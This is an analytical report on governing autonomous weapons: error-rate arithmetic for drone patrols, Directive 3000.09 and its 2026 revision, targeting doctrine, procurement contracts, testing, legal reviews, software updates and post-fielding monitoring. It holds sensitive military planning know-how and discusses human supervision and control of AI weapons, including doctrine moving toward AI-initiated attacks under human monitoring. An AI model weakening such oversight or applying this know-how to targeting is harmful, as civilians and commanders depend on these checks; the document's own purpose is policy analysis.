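The independence assumption fails if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the drone attacks every milk tanker and no other civilian vehicle, and one vehicle in 1,000 is a tanker. The drone's average error rate is still 0.1%. But on the road to a dairy, where one vehicle in ten is a tanker, the large patrol has a 96% chance of at least one wrongful attack and the small patrol a 10% chance.

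Errors may also cluster in time. Low sun might, for example, cause all of them by raising the error rate to 10% on one patrol in 100. The chance of at least one error on the large patrol would then fall from 3% to about 1%, but a large patrol in low sun would wrongly attack three vehicles on average, if it carried enough missiles. Several drones with the same software would all make the mistake at the same time. Doctrine should therefore also limit the number of attacks before a person has to check the results.

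### From test results to orders

An army needs seven steps to turn test results into rules that a unit can follow:

1. *Operating envelope.* Testers show the drone 3,000 civilian vehicles on farmland in dry daylight, and it attacks none of them. If the trials are independent, this supports an error rate of no more than 0.1%, with 95% confidence. They have few results after dark, so the doctrine permits daylight patrols only.

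2. *Conditions for activation.* Suppose the army accepts a 0.5% chance of a wrongful attack per patrol. Area multiplied by hours must then be no more than 0.005 ÷ (0.001 × 2) = 2.5, which allows 5 km² for half an hour or 1 km² for two and a half hours. If scouts count 20 vehicles per square kilometre per hour instead of two, the limit drops to 0.25. Someone therefore has to estimate the traffic before launch.

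3. *Authority to approve.* A battalion commander may approve patrols within the limit. Anything larger needs written approval from a headquarters that is under less pressure to find the launcher.

4. *Supervision.* The doctrine sets how many drones one operator may watch. If each drone displays its target for ten seconds before firing, an operator with four drones may have to judge two targets at once.

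5. *Abort.* Operators need to know the last moment at which an order to stop still works. If nobody can divert the missile in flight, that moment is before launch. The patrol should also end automatically if its time runs out or the drone loses track of its position.

6. *Training.* Operators practise estimating traffic, recognizing conditions outside the envelope and aborting attacks.

7. *Exercises.* Units apply the rules against opponents who jam the radio link and hide launchers among civilian lorries. If crews keep breaking a limit because they can't do the job within it, the army should find out before a war.

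### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains the main US rules. It replaced a 2012 version and covers weapons that select their own targets and many that attack targets chosen by an operator. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it would apply to the squad's armed drone but not to the scouting version. It also doesn't seem to cover a language model that only advises a headquarters.

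The central requirement is that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing an opportunity to clear up ambiguities from the 2012 version.

This judgement need not come just before each attack. The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further action by an operator. Yet a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the text unless the loop includes the decision to launch.

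One rule, similar to the limits on the patrol, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. A jammed drone can't ask, so it has to stop when it reaches a limit. The rule sets no maximum time or area, so a two-day search of 500 km² complies with it if that is what the commander intends.

Tests must be realistic, include opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Trained operators must have an interface they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the necessary training, and must review doctrine periodically. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable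 levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review, so moving the patrol drone from farmland to a city would probably need one.

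Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects. The exemptions themselves set limits on target, purpose and supervision, but a weapon that stays within them isn't necessarily safe. The Patriot batteries that hit two friendly aircraft in 2003 would seem to qualify for an exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements.

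### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) links the update to a policy of faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers". It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but its list of qualities doesn't include predictability or explainability. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

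The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon was still working on the revision after UN talks that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) doesn't mention a new version in December. The 2023 text was probably still in force then, though the lack of a mention is weak evidence.

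Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would reduce the risks to troops, allies and partners if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-recognition experiments and worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

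Annual reviews would keep the rules more up to date with the technology, but crews need time to learn new rules. The Pentagon could keep the same approval procedure and change a weapon's limits when its software changes.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change. The definition of an autonomous weapon would include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone that carries out the attack. The present definition is based on what a system does, so it arguably covers the software and drone together. Making this explicit would still help, because otherwise a programme office could submit the drone for review without the software that directs it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update and points to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

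A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon couldn't then drop it on its own. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would involve, so officials would keep most of their freedom to interpret it.

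### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

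Letting a system attack unless the operator objects, instead of requiring approval for each attack, can change what happens when the operator runs out of time. Suppose software proposes 40 attacks in an hour, four of them wrong, and the operator can examine only 30. If each attack needs approval, the other ten don't happen, though on average nine of them would have been valid. If the system attacks unless the operator objects, all ten go ahead, including, on average, one that is wrong. Doctrine should state, for each kind of target, whether the army would rather lose the valid attacks or accept the wrongful one.

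A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe current practice, since the new chapter is about the future. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

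Limits on area and duration do little to prevent errors in a target list. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, having labelled it a military facility because of outdated data. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Doctrine for decision-support systems therefore needs other limits, such as a maximum age for the evidence behind each target. Bloomberg also raises the possibility of automatically checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. This check might have caught the error at the school, but it would miss a building whose use had changed since the maps were last updated.

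### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Project Agincourt, the team planning it, aims to have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. National Law Review says the command is still a concept. The president could create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

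The mission statement Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost, but not testing or predictability. A single headquarters could still improve doctrine by collecting test results and mission recordings from every service and setting the same limits for all units that use the same drone.

Officers whose success depends on fielding drones quickly might also decide how safe the drones need to be. The Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing, which would increase this risk. Congress could reduce it by leaving the final decision on test results and limits to officials outside the command.

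### British and Chinese approaches

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across the ministry, including software that advises staff. It implements a set of ethical principles, one of which is that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for applying the policy, and projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval.

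The policy's breadth is an advantage for decision-support systems. A headquarters that wanted a language model to draft evacuation plans would have to consider who needs to understand the model's advice, even though the model isn't a weapon. But a policy that also has to suit maintenance software can't be specific about how large an area an armed drone may search, so the teams responsible for each weapon have to work that out.

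China publishes little about what its commanders may do with autonomous weapons. One of its clearest public statements is a 2022 working paper for UN talks, which sets out a diplomatic position rather than doctrine for units. The paper lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control for an entire task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expect.

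If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the category is very narrow. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside it even if the drone searched 500 km² for two days. The last feature addresses predictability, but a classifier with fixed parameters can also behave in ways its users don't expect. The US rule on time and area is more useful to a commander because it applies to weapons that people can stop but may not stop in time.

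### The case for tight limits

In 2021, the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that attack people. For all others, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in time.

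The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons covers both how engineers design a weapon and how forces use it, so the patrol drone might be lawful over 1 km² of quiet farmland but unlawful over a city. This is sensible because the drone's effects depend as much on where it flies as on its software.

It is difficult to decide how much understanding is sufficient. If states require an explanation for each classification, they may rule out every weapon with a complex classifier, including one that attacks only warships far from civilians. If they require only a general description of the software, they may rule out very little. A workable treaty would probably need to give examples of sufficient understanding, or require states to show evidence for a weapon's effects in the place where they intend to use it.

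The ban on attacking people would rule out the squad's armed drone. The main practical argument for the ban is that a person's status can change in seconds. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, while a rocket launcher usually remains one. A state that can't accept a total ban could still require approval for each attack on a person.

ARI, a US advocacy group, bases its case on military effectiveness. It argues that trained models can give confident but wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions, and that supervisors short of time end up approving whatever the machine proposes. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that must react quickly would be exempt.

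Five seconds is better than none, but participants in the aircraft-recognition experiments had seven or ten seconds, and some still followed wrong advice. The time an operator needs also depends on the task. An operator may recognize a warship in five seconds but not tell a crutch from a rifle in a dark corridor. The law could set a minimum, with doctrine requiring more time for harder decisions.

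Some commanders also want firm evidence before they rely on such weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, AP reports. But he said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

### What jamming and speed cost

The main argument against tight limits is that drones can be jammed. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, and according to CSIS, many crash or drift off course when they lose it. If doctrine requires a person to approve every attack, an opponent with a good jammer can stop the attacks without shooting down any drones. Keeping operators linked to drones also takes more people. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone requires three to six.

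Speed matters most in defence. A missile flying at 700 m/s covers 3.5 km during ARI's five seconds, and a ship may not detect it until it is closer than that. This supports exemptions for defensive weapons, but it doesn't show that a drone hunting parked launchers should be exempt too.

Limits on area and time also let targets escape. Suppose launchers appear at random in the farmland, on average one per 10 km² per hour. The large patrol has about a 78% chance of finding at least one, and the small patrol about 5%. If a launcher is firing on a town, a commander might reasonably accept a higher risk to passing vehicles.

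CSIS calls for the United States to start experimenting now, mainly in training and exercises. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But it also acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, so it is unclear how much Russia has gained from autonomy itself. The United States could also experiment in exercises while keeping tight limits in war, and the experiments would provide evidence for relaxing those limits.

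ARI accepts that jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy, but points out that it also prevents a person from stopping a mistake. Both points are right. Doctrine should probably set separate limits for use with and without a link, since an onboard timer and map still work when the radio doesn't. In the patrol example, if a supervisor stops half of wrongful attacks, the drone can search 5 km² for an hour at a 0.5% risk. Without a link, it can search for half an hour at the same risk. The army loses some range but doesn't have to ground the drone, although the area limit will fail if the opponent can also mislead the drone's navigation.

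### Whether limits survive a war

A commander whose troops are under rocket fire has an obvious reason to extend the patrol. The harm from the rockets is immediate, while the extra risk to civilian vehicles is a small probability calculated in peacetime. One extension will usually cause no accident, which makes the next easier to approve.

Approval procedures can add to this pressure. In September 2026, Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the fielding of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that any rejected request needs a signed explanation. Weighing delay is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, and the memo doesn't change the rules on using these defences. But if officials have to justify every refusal but not every approval,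 they will tend to approve. Requiring a short explanation for both would remove that bias.

Guidance can also fail through neglect, even without an emergency. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. People can't follow limits they haven't been taught, and the office that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, however, some were at an early stage, and the memo wasn't binding.

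Treaties may hold better than doctrine because a state that breaks one faces consequences abroad. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC, cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as evidence that global rules can restrain the use of weapons, according to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure. US and Russian negotiators have already had the word "predictably" removed from a UN draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

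Armies can make limits harder to erode by building them into the machine. If the patrol drone needs a code from a higher headquarters to search for longer or over a wider area, a battalion can't extend the patrol just by ignoring a manual. The drone can record each extension, and the code can expire after a day so that somebody has to decide again. A battalion that loses contact with the headquarters can't request a code, so the army may want to issue a few emergency codes in advance and investigate every use.

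Exercises can show whether these arrangements work. Examiners can give a staff a losing battle, a jammed link and a drone that could probably find the launcher if it searched twice the permitted area. If most commanders use the emergency codes within the first hour, the army should expect the same in war. It should either tighten control of the codes or test the drone over the larger area its units will search.

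## Buying, approving and rechecking a system

The limits in a doctrine are only as good as the test results behind them, and those results describe one version of a system on the day somebody tested it. Before a squad takes its drone into an apartment block, the manufacturer has to supply evidence that the drone works. Independent testers have to check that evidence, lawyers have to review the armed version, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. A month later, the manufacturer may update the software. A sensible division of the work would look like this:

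| Step | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Manufacturer | The ministry's own engineers | Any change to the software |
| Independent test | Testers outside the programme | A senior test official | New software, users or enemy tactics |
| Legal review | Testers and planners | Military lawyers | A new use, or the discovery of a fault |
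| Fielding | Programme office | An official outside it | A fixed date, or missions outside the operating envelope |
| Monitoring | Units using the drone | An office that sees every unit's reports | New reports that contradict it |

### What the contract must secure

An army has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, call the contract a critical opportunity because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. They want states to write testable and contractually enforceable requirements before inviting bids. For example, a state could test and enforce a 2% limit on false alarms in lit rooms, measured on pictures the manufacturer has never seen, but not a requirement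 that "the drone must be reliable".

For the drone, the contract needs at least four terms:

1. *Access to the model.* Testers need a copy of the classifier that they can run as often as they like. They also need its stated probabilities, since they can't measure calibration from labels alone. A manufacturer that fears copying could place the model in a laboratory that both sides trust.

2. *Data records.* The manufacturer lists where and when it collected its training pictures, who labelled them and which ones a computer generated. Without this list, testers can't be sure that their independent pictures show different buildings.

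3. *Test rights.* Testers may try the drone at any time, including after delivery, and may hire a team to deceive it. The manufacturer can't stop them from sharing bad results with the rest of the government.

4. *Notice of changes.* The manufacturer announces every update, explains what it changes and installs nothing until the army agrees. The army can also go back to the previous version.

The fourth term conflicts with a common way of selling software. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. The army always has the newest version but never a finished product to test. A headquarters could approve a language model on Monday and use a different one by Friday. A fixed copy avoids this but misses security fixes, so the contract should keep the headquarters on one version until testers release the next.

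These terms cost money, and some companies may refuse to bid. Goussac and Boulanin report that technology firms already blame cumbersome procedures for keeping them out of the defence market. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test protocols, so that companies can design for these from the start.

An army also needs engineers who can use the rights it has bought, and buyers who know which contract terms have worked in other purchases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Department of Defense, weren't yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

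### Limits set by the supplier

Suppliers can also restrict what the buyer does with a model. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that in a January strategy the Pentagon called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Early in 2026, the Pentagon clashed over such restrictions with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a company shouldn't have a veto over military operations.

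Both positions have some merit for predictability. A developer often knows where its model fails, so a restriction based on test results is useful information. But a commander can't plan around a restriction that takes effect in the middle of an operation, as the content filter that cut off briefs in the evacuation tests would have. The contract should list every restriction in advance, with the evidence for those based on reliability, and bar the supplier from switching off a fielded system without notice. Removing a restriction doesn't make the model more reliable, so if the Pentagon gets one removed, its testers still have to examine the newly permitted use.

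### Testers who can say no

A manufacturer profits when its drone passes a test, and a programme office looks successful when it delivers on time, so neither is well placed to decide that the drone isn't ready. Outside testers can make that decision more freely, but they are often brought in late. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for major weapons programmes largely left these practices out, although the policies for software and urgent purchases included some.

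Testers who join early can point out untestable requirements while they are still easy to change. They may also grow attached to a design they helped shape. An army can reduce this risk by having one team advise the developers and another evaluate the system using its own test images.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress, to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster.

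There may well have been some duplication, since the armed services run their own operational tests. But the services also want the weapons, so an outside check is valuable. AI adds to the work because earlier test results may not hold after an update. According to GAO, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. If each were updated once a month, there would be about 4,500 updates a year. Forty-six people working in pairs, with two weeks for each update, could check about 600 a year.

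No central office of a plausible size could examine every update, even though the office doesn't oversee all these projects and many updates are trivial. It could examine every update to a weapon's targeting and a random tenth of the others. A programme that skipped its tests on twelve monthly non-targeting updates would have a 72% chance of facing a check within the year, which is probably enough to discourage skipping.

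### The legal weapons review

Lawyers need the test results too. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

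Lawyers reviewing the armed drone would start with its intended use, meaning the kind of building, the people likely to be inside and the commander's reason for the attack. They would then use the drone's error rates for those conditions, not their overall average, to judge whether it can distinguish fighters from civilians well enough. They can approve the drone, reject it or attach conditions. For example, they might allow attacks on the militia outpost but forbid them in the apartment block, where about two in three alerts are for an unarmed person.

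Countries time their reviews differently. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) notes that people often see the review as a single hurdle just before adoption. Britain instead reviews weapons at key points in procurement, which makes it cheaper to correct a design. Belgium repeats a review if relevant information emerges later. Few states disclose much about their reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough they are.

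Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review covers decision-support systems, because such software may not count as a "means or method of warfare". States can review it even if the law doesn't require them to, and they should if it nominates targets, since errors in a target list can lead to as many civilian deaths as a faulty weapon.

Kwik also distinguishes between a change in a system and a change in what people know about it. Most rules require a repeat review only when the system changes. Even the broader list in Directive 3000.09 leaves out the discovery of a fault that was there from the start. If squads find that the drone flags men with crutches, the drone hasn't changed, but the lawyers didn't know about the fault when they approved it. States should make such a discovery a reason for a new review.

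### One software update

Suppose the manufacturer tries to fix the fault by retraining the classifier on 5,000 new pictures of crutches, canes and umbrellas, then offers the result to the army as version 2.

| Part | What changes | Earlier results that still hold | What testers must run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Potentially every parameter | None automatically | Error rates in each condition, calibration, attempts to deceive it |
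| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Its code stays the same, but it reads the classifier's internal numbers | None automatically | Detection and needless-warning rates |
| Onboard hardware | Nothing | Camera, battery and radio tests | Time taken per picture |
| Flight software | Nothing | Tests of wall avoidance and of staying inside the building | A sample of whole missions, since new labels may send the drone to different rooms |
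| Squad | Nothing | Skill in launching and recovering the drone | Drills on which objects the drone now confuses |

Testers run both versions on the same 15,000 pictures of unarmed people. Version 1 wrongly flags 300 of them and version 2 flags 240. Version 2 may have corrected 110 of the old mistakes and made 50 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve people holding a child against one shoulder, the army should reject version 2 for use in inhabited buildings, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

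Testers should also compare each version with the last one that went through a full review, as well as with the version just before it. If every monthly update changes the labels on 1% of people, the version in use three years later could disagree with the original on as many as 36%, even though each update seemed minor.

If a full retest takes six weeks and updates arrive monthly, each version will be out of date before its results arrive. The army could accept four updates a year instead. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, this lowers the yearly risk of at least one such fault from 11% to 4%. The reduction is smaller if the quarterly updates make bigger changes. Waiting is also riskier when opponents are already exploiting a weakness that an update repairs. For urgent updates like these, the army needs a short list of tests agreed beforehand,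 such as error rates in each condition, time per picture and a few flights.

The lawyers don't necessarily have to start again. Kwik thinks that not every adjustment to a model's parameters invalidates its review, since small ones don't fundamentally change its behaviour. For version 2, the lawyers could read the list of new mistakes and confirm their earlier approval if it reveals no new danger to civilians. But the 50 people with children would require a full review.

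Several people should be able to stop version 2. Testers can withhold it, lawyers can withdraw their approval, and a squad leader can ground the squad's own drones. The office that collects reports from all units can ground every drone. Only the official who approved the drone for service should be able to reverse a general halt, and only by giving written reasons. A halt can also lead to deaths if squads then have to search buildings without a drone. The army should therefore keep version 1 ready and tell squads to disregard any "armed" label on a person leaning on something until someone has looked again.

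### Monitoring and investigation

After fielding, squads record each alert and, when they can, whether the person was really armed. A squad that confirms 100 people a week were unarmed would expect two false alerts among them at the usual false-alarm rate of 2%. It might call for an investigation at six or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks if the rate hadn't changed. If the rate doubled, the squad would reach six in only about one week in five. Ten such squads that pool their records could investigate at 30 or more false alerts. They would have about a 95% chance of detecting the doubling in the first week, and would still investigate by chance in only about 2% of weeks at the usual rate.

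Some errors will never be recorded. A squad that stays out of a room because the drone labeled a man inside as a gunman may never learn that he was holding a crutch. As part of monitoring, soldiers should therefore occasionally check a random sample of labels, including those that raised no alarm.

If the drone may have killed a civilian, investigators first secure its records and the exact software version. They run the recorded pictures through that version again, then run altered copies, for example with the crutch removed or the corridor brightened, to narrow down the cause. They also examine what people did. If the tablet showed a correct label and nobody was watching, the remedy is better training. Finally, they ask whether other units have seen anything similar, and add the case to the tests that later versions must pass.

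Kwik suggests design standards that would require systems to log all their inputs and outputs, like an aircraft's flight recorder. At ten pictures a second and half a megabyte each, a 20-minute flight produces about six gigabytes, which fits on a small memory card. Logging is harder for the armed drone, because it destroys its own card when it attacks. It would have to transmit its last few pictures first, and a jammer could prevent that.

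### Whether a second accident is avoidable

Kwik mainly argues that a first accident may be unavoidable, but that armies can significantly reduce the risk of it happening again. He gives two invented cases. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on traditional local clothing, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to err. Testers had tried typical regional clothing, but not from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a language model urgently, which leads it to prioritize speed over accuracy. After a month, a report from a non-governmental organization reveals that many of the approved targets were civilians.

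His remedy is iterative assessment, in which lawyers treat their approval as provisional, keep collecting data after fielding, and can add restrictions that take effect immediately. Because these reviews take time, units also have to look for harm to civilians after each attack, share reports with neighbouring units and higher headquarters, and change how they use the system without waiting for the lawyers.

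In the clothing case, Kwik would accept a platoon commander grounding the drones, using them only after surveillance finds no local civilians in the area, or keeping them for defence where no civilians are present. He would not accept flying them whenever nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing, because the clothing is at that point only a guess at the cause. The reports show that the drones misidentify local civilians, so the precaution should cover all local civilians until somebody establishes why.

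This works only if people notice the accidents. A simple estimate is:

average accidents before a halt = reports needed ÷ share of accidents reported + accidents while headquarters decides

If a headquarters needs three reports to see a pattern, units recognize and report one accident in five, and two more accidents happen while the headquarters decides what to do, the total is 3 ÷ 0.2 + 2 = 17 accidents. At that reporting rate, the first accident the headquarters hears about may be the fifth to happen. Raising the rate to four in five cuts the total to about six. If ten platoons report only one accident in five, don't share their reports, and each wait for three of their own, the total could exceed 150 in a long enough campaign, so Kwik is right to emphasize shared reporting.

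The benefit also depends on how many faults there are. If one hidden fault causes an accident in 1% of missions, repairing it removes the whole risk. If 100 different faults each cause an accident in one mission in 10,000, the total risk is the same, but repairing the first one discovered leaves a rate of 0.99%. Each accident would then have a new cause, so an army could learn from all of them and still reduce the risk very little. Iterative assessment therefore works best against common faults with a shared cause, and a high rate of unrelated accidents is a reason to withdraw the system. Kwik would similarly retire the language model pending extensive tests, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation.

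First accidents may also be easier to avoid than Kwik's cases imply. He acknowledges that testers might have caught the language model's fault by simulating a stressful headquarters, though they might also have worded their questions differently from real officers. It is reasonable to have several officers reword each prompt when testing such models. An army that regards the first accident as inevitable has less reason to pay for this testing.

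Kwik argues that a commander's failure to act isn't unreasonable if nobody has established that a risk was foreseeable. This is fair to the commander, but it also means an army could protect its officers from legal blame by not looking for mistakes. States should therefore make collecting reports a duty in itself.

Doctrine often already calls for collecting such data. NATO's procedure for choosing targets, for example, ends with an assessment of each attack. But Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan's finding that US assessments lacked resources, gathered incomplete data and focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. He accepts that tracking civilian harm in detail after every attack may divert surveillance aircraft and staff from other work. A force that can't do this for every attack could do it for a random sample and for all attacks by newly updated systems.

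### How practice compares with policy

Evidence on what the Pentagon does comes mainly from a GAO survey of ten AI projects. Four officials reported requirements that did not align with the responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure about monitoring. A 2022 plan divided applying the tenets into 64 tasks. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

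EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials in the survey did expect continuous monitoring, and that nine of the ten organizations had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Six officials said their offices had identified operational risks. The other four are more worrying, since a project to recognize targets or speed up decisions surely has such risks.

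The sample can't show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, finding problems in three would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 7% to 65% across all projects. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy that prioritized speed, so current practice may be better or worse.

The findings about the central office are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The council where officials were supposed to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organizations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that gap. The council still has no charter defining roles or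 how often it meets.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage, but officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had neither written the charter nor addressed the shortage by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published its report.

In a speech in January, Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations. Daniels is right about a drone that misidentifies people, since that fault harms both the mission and civilians. The two aims conflict when a three-month check finds nothing wrong, because the check has only delayed the system. Officials can't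 know in advance which checks will find nothing, but they can reserve the long ones for systems whose errors could kill.

### The 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make much of this procedure legally binding on the Pentagon if enacted. The text Coons published still has blanks for the bill's number and committee.

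The bill requires a review before development and another before fielding, each with a legal review. The second must also confirm that monitoring is in place to detect changes in data, surroundings and use that could make the system fail. The operational test director would ensure that later changes get appropriate tests. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the bill also applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which seems to include some software that only advises commanders.

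Each approval would last three years. An expiry date is a good idea because without one, nobody has to check whether old evidence still applies. But a system updated monthly would change 36 times in that period, and the bill also treats any "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. The Pentagon could prevent gradual drift by requiring each new version to be compared with the one reviewers examined.

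During a conflict, or for a compelling national interest, an under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year". The text sets no maximum, so a waiver granted during a conflict could continue after the conflict ends.

The bill's choice of reviewer also makes the review less independent. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify systems at both stages, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. Since August 2025, this under secretary has also overseen the office that leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and so would be checking systems that their own staff may have promoted. Giving the operational test director the power to block fielding would be a simple improvement, provided the director has enough staff to use it.

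### Certificates and combat records

Traditional procurement can be too slow for software. Goussac and Boulanin note that the US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months. In Ukraine, opponents can develop countermeasures within months, so a drone that takes a year to certify may be ineffective by the time it is approved.

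Ukraine took a faster route because it was short of tanks and artillery. It bought and adapted commercial drones, then built up its own industry. Brave1, a state initiative founded in April 2023, connects soldiers with companies and supports rapid research and operational testing.

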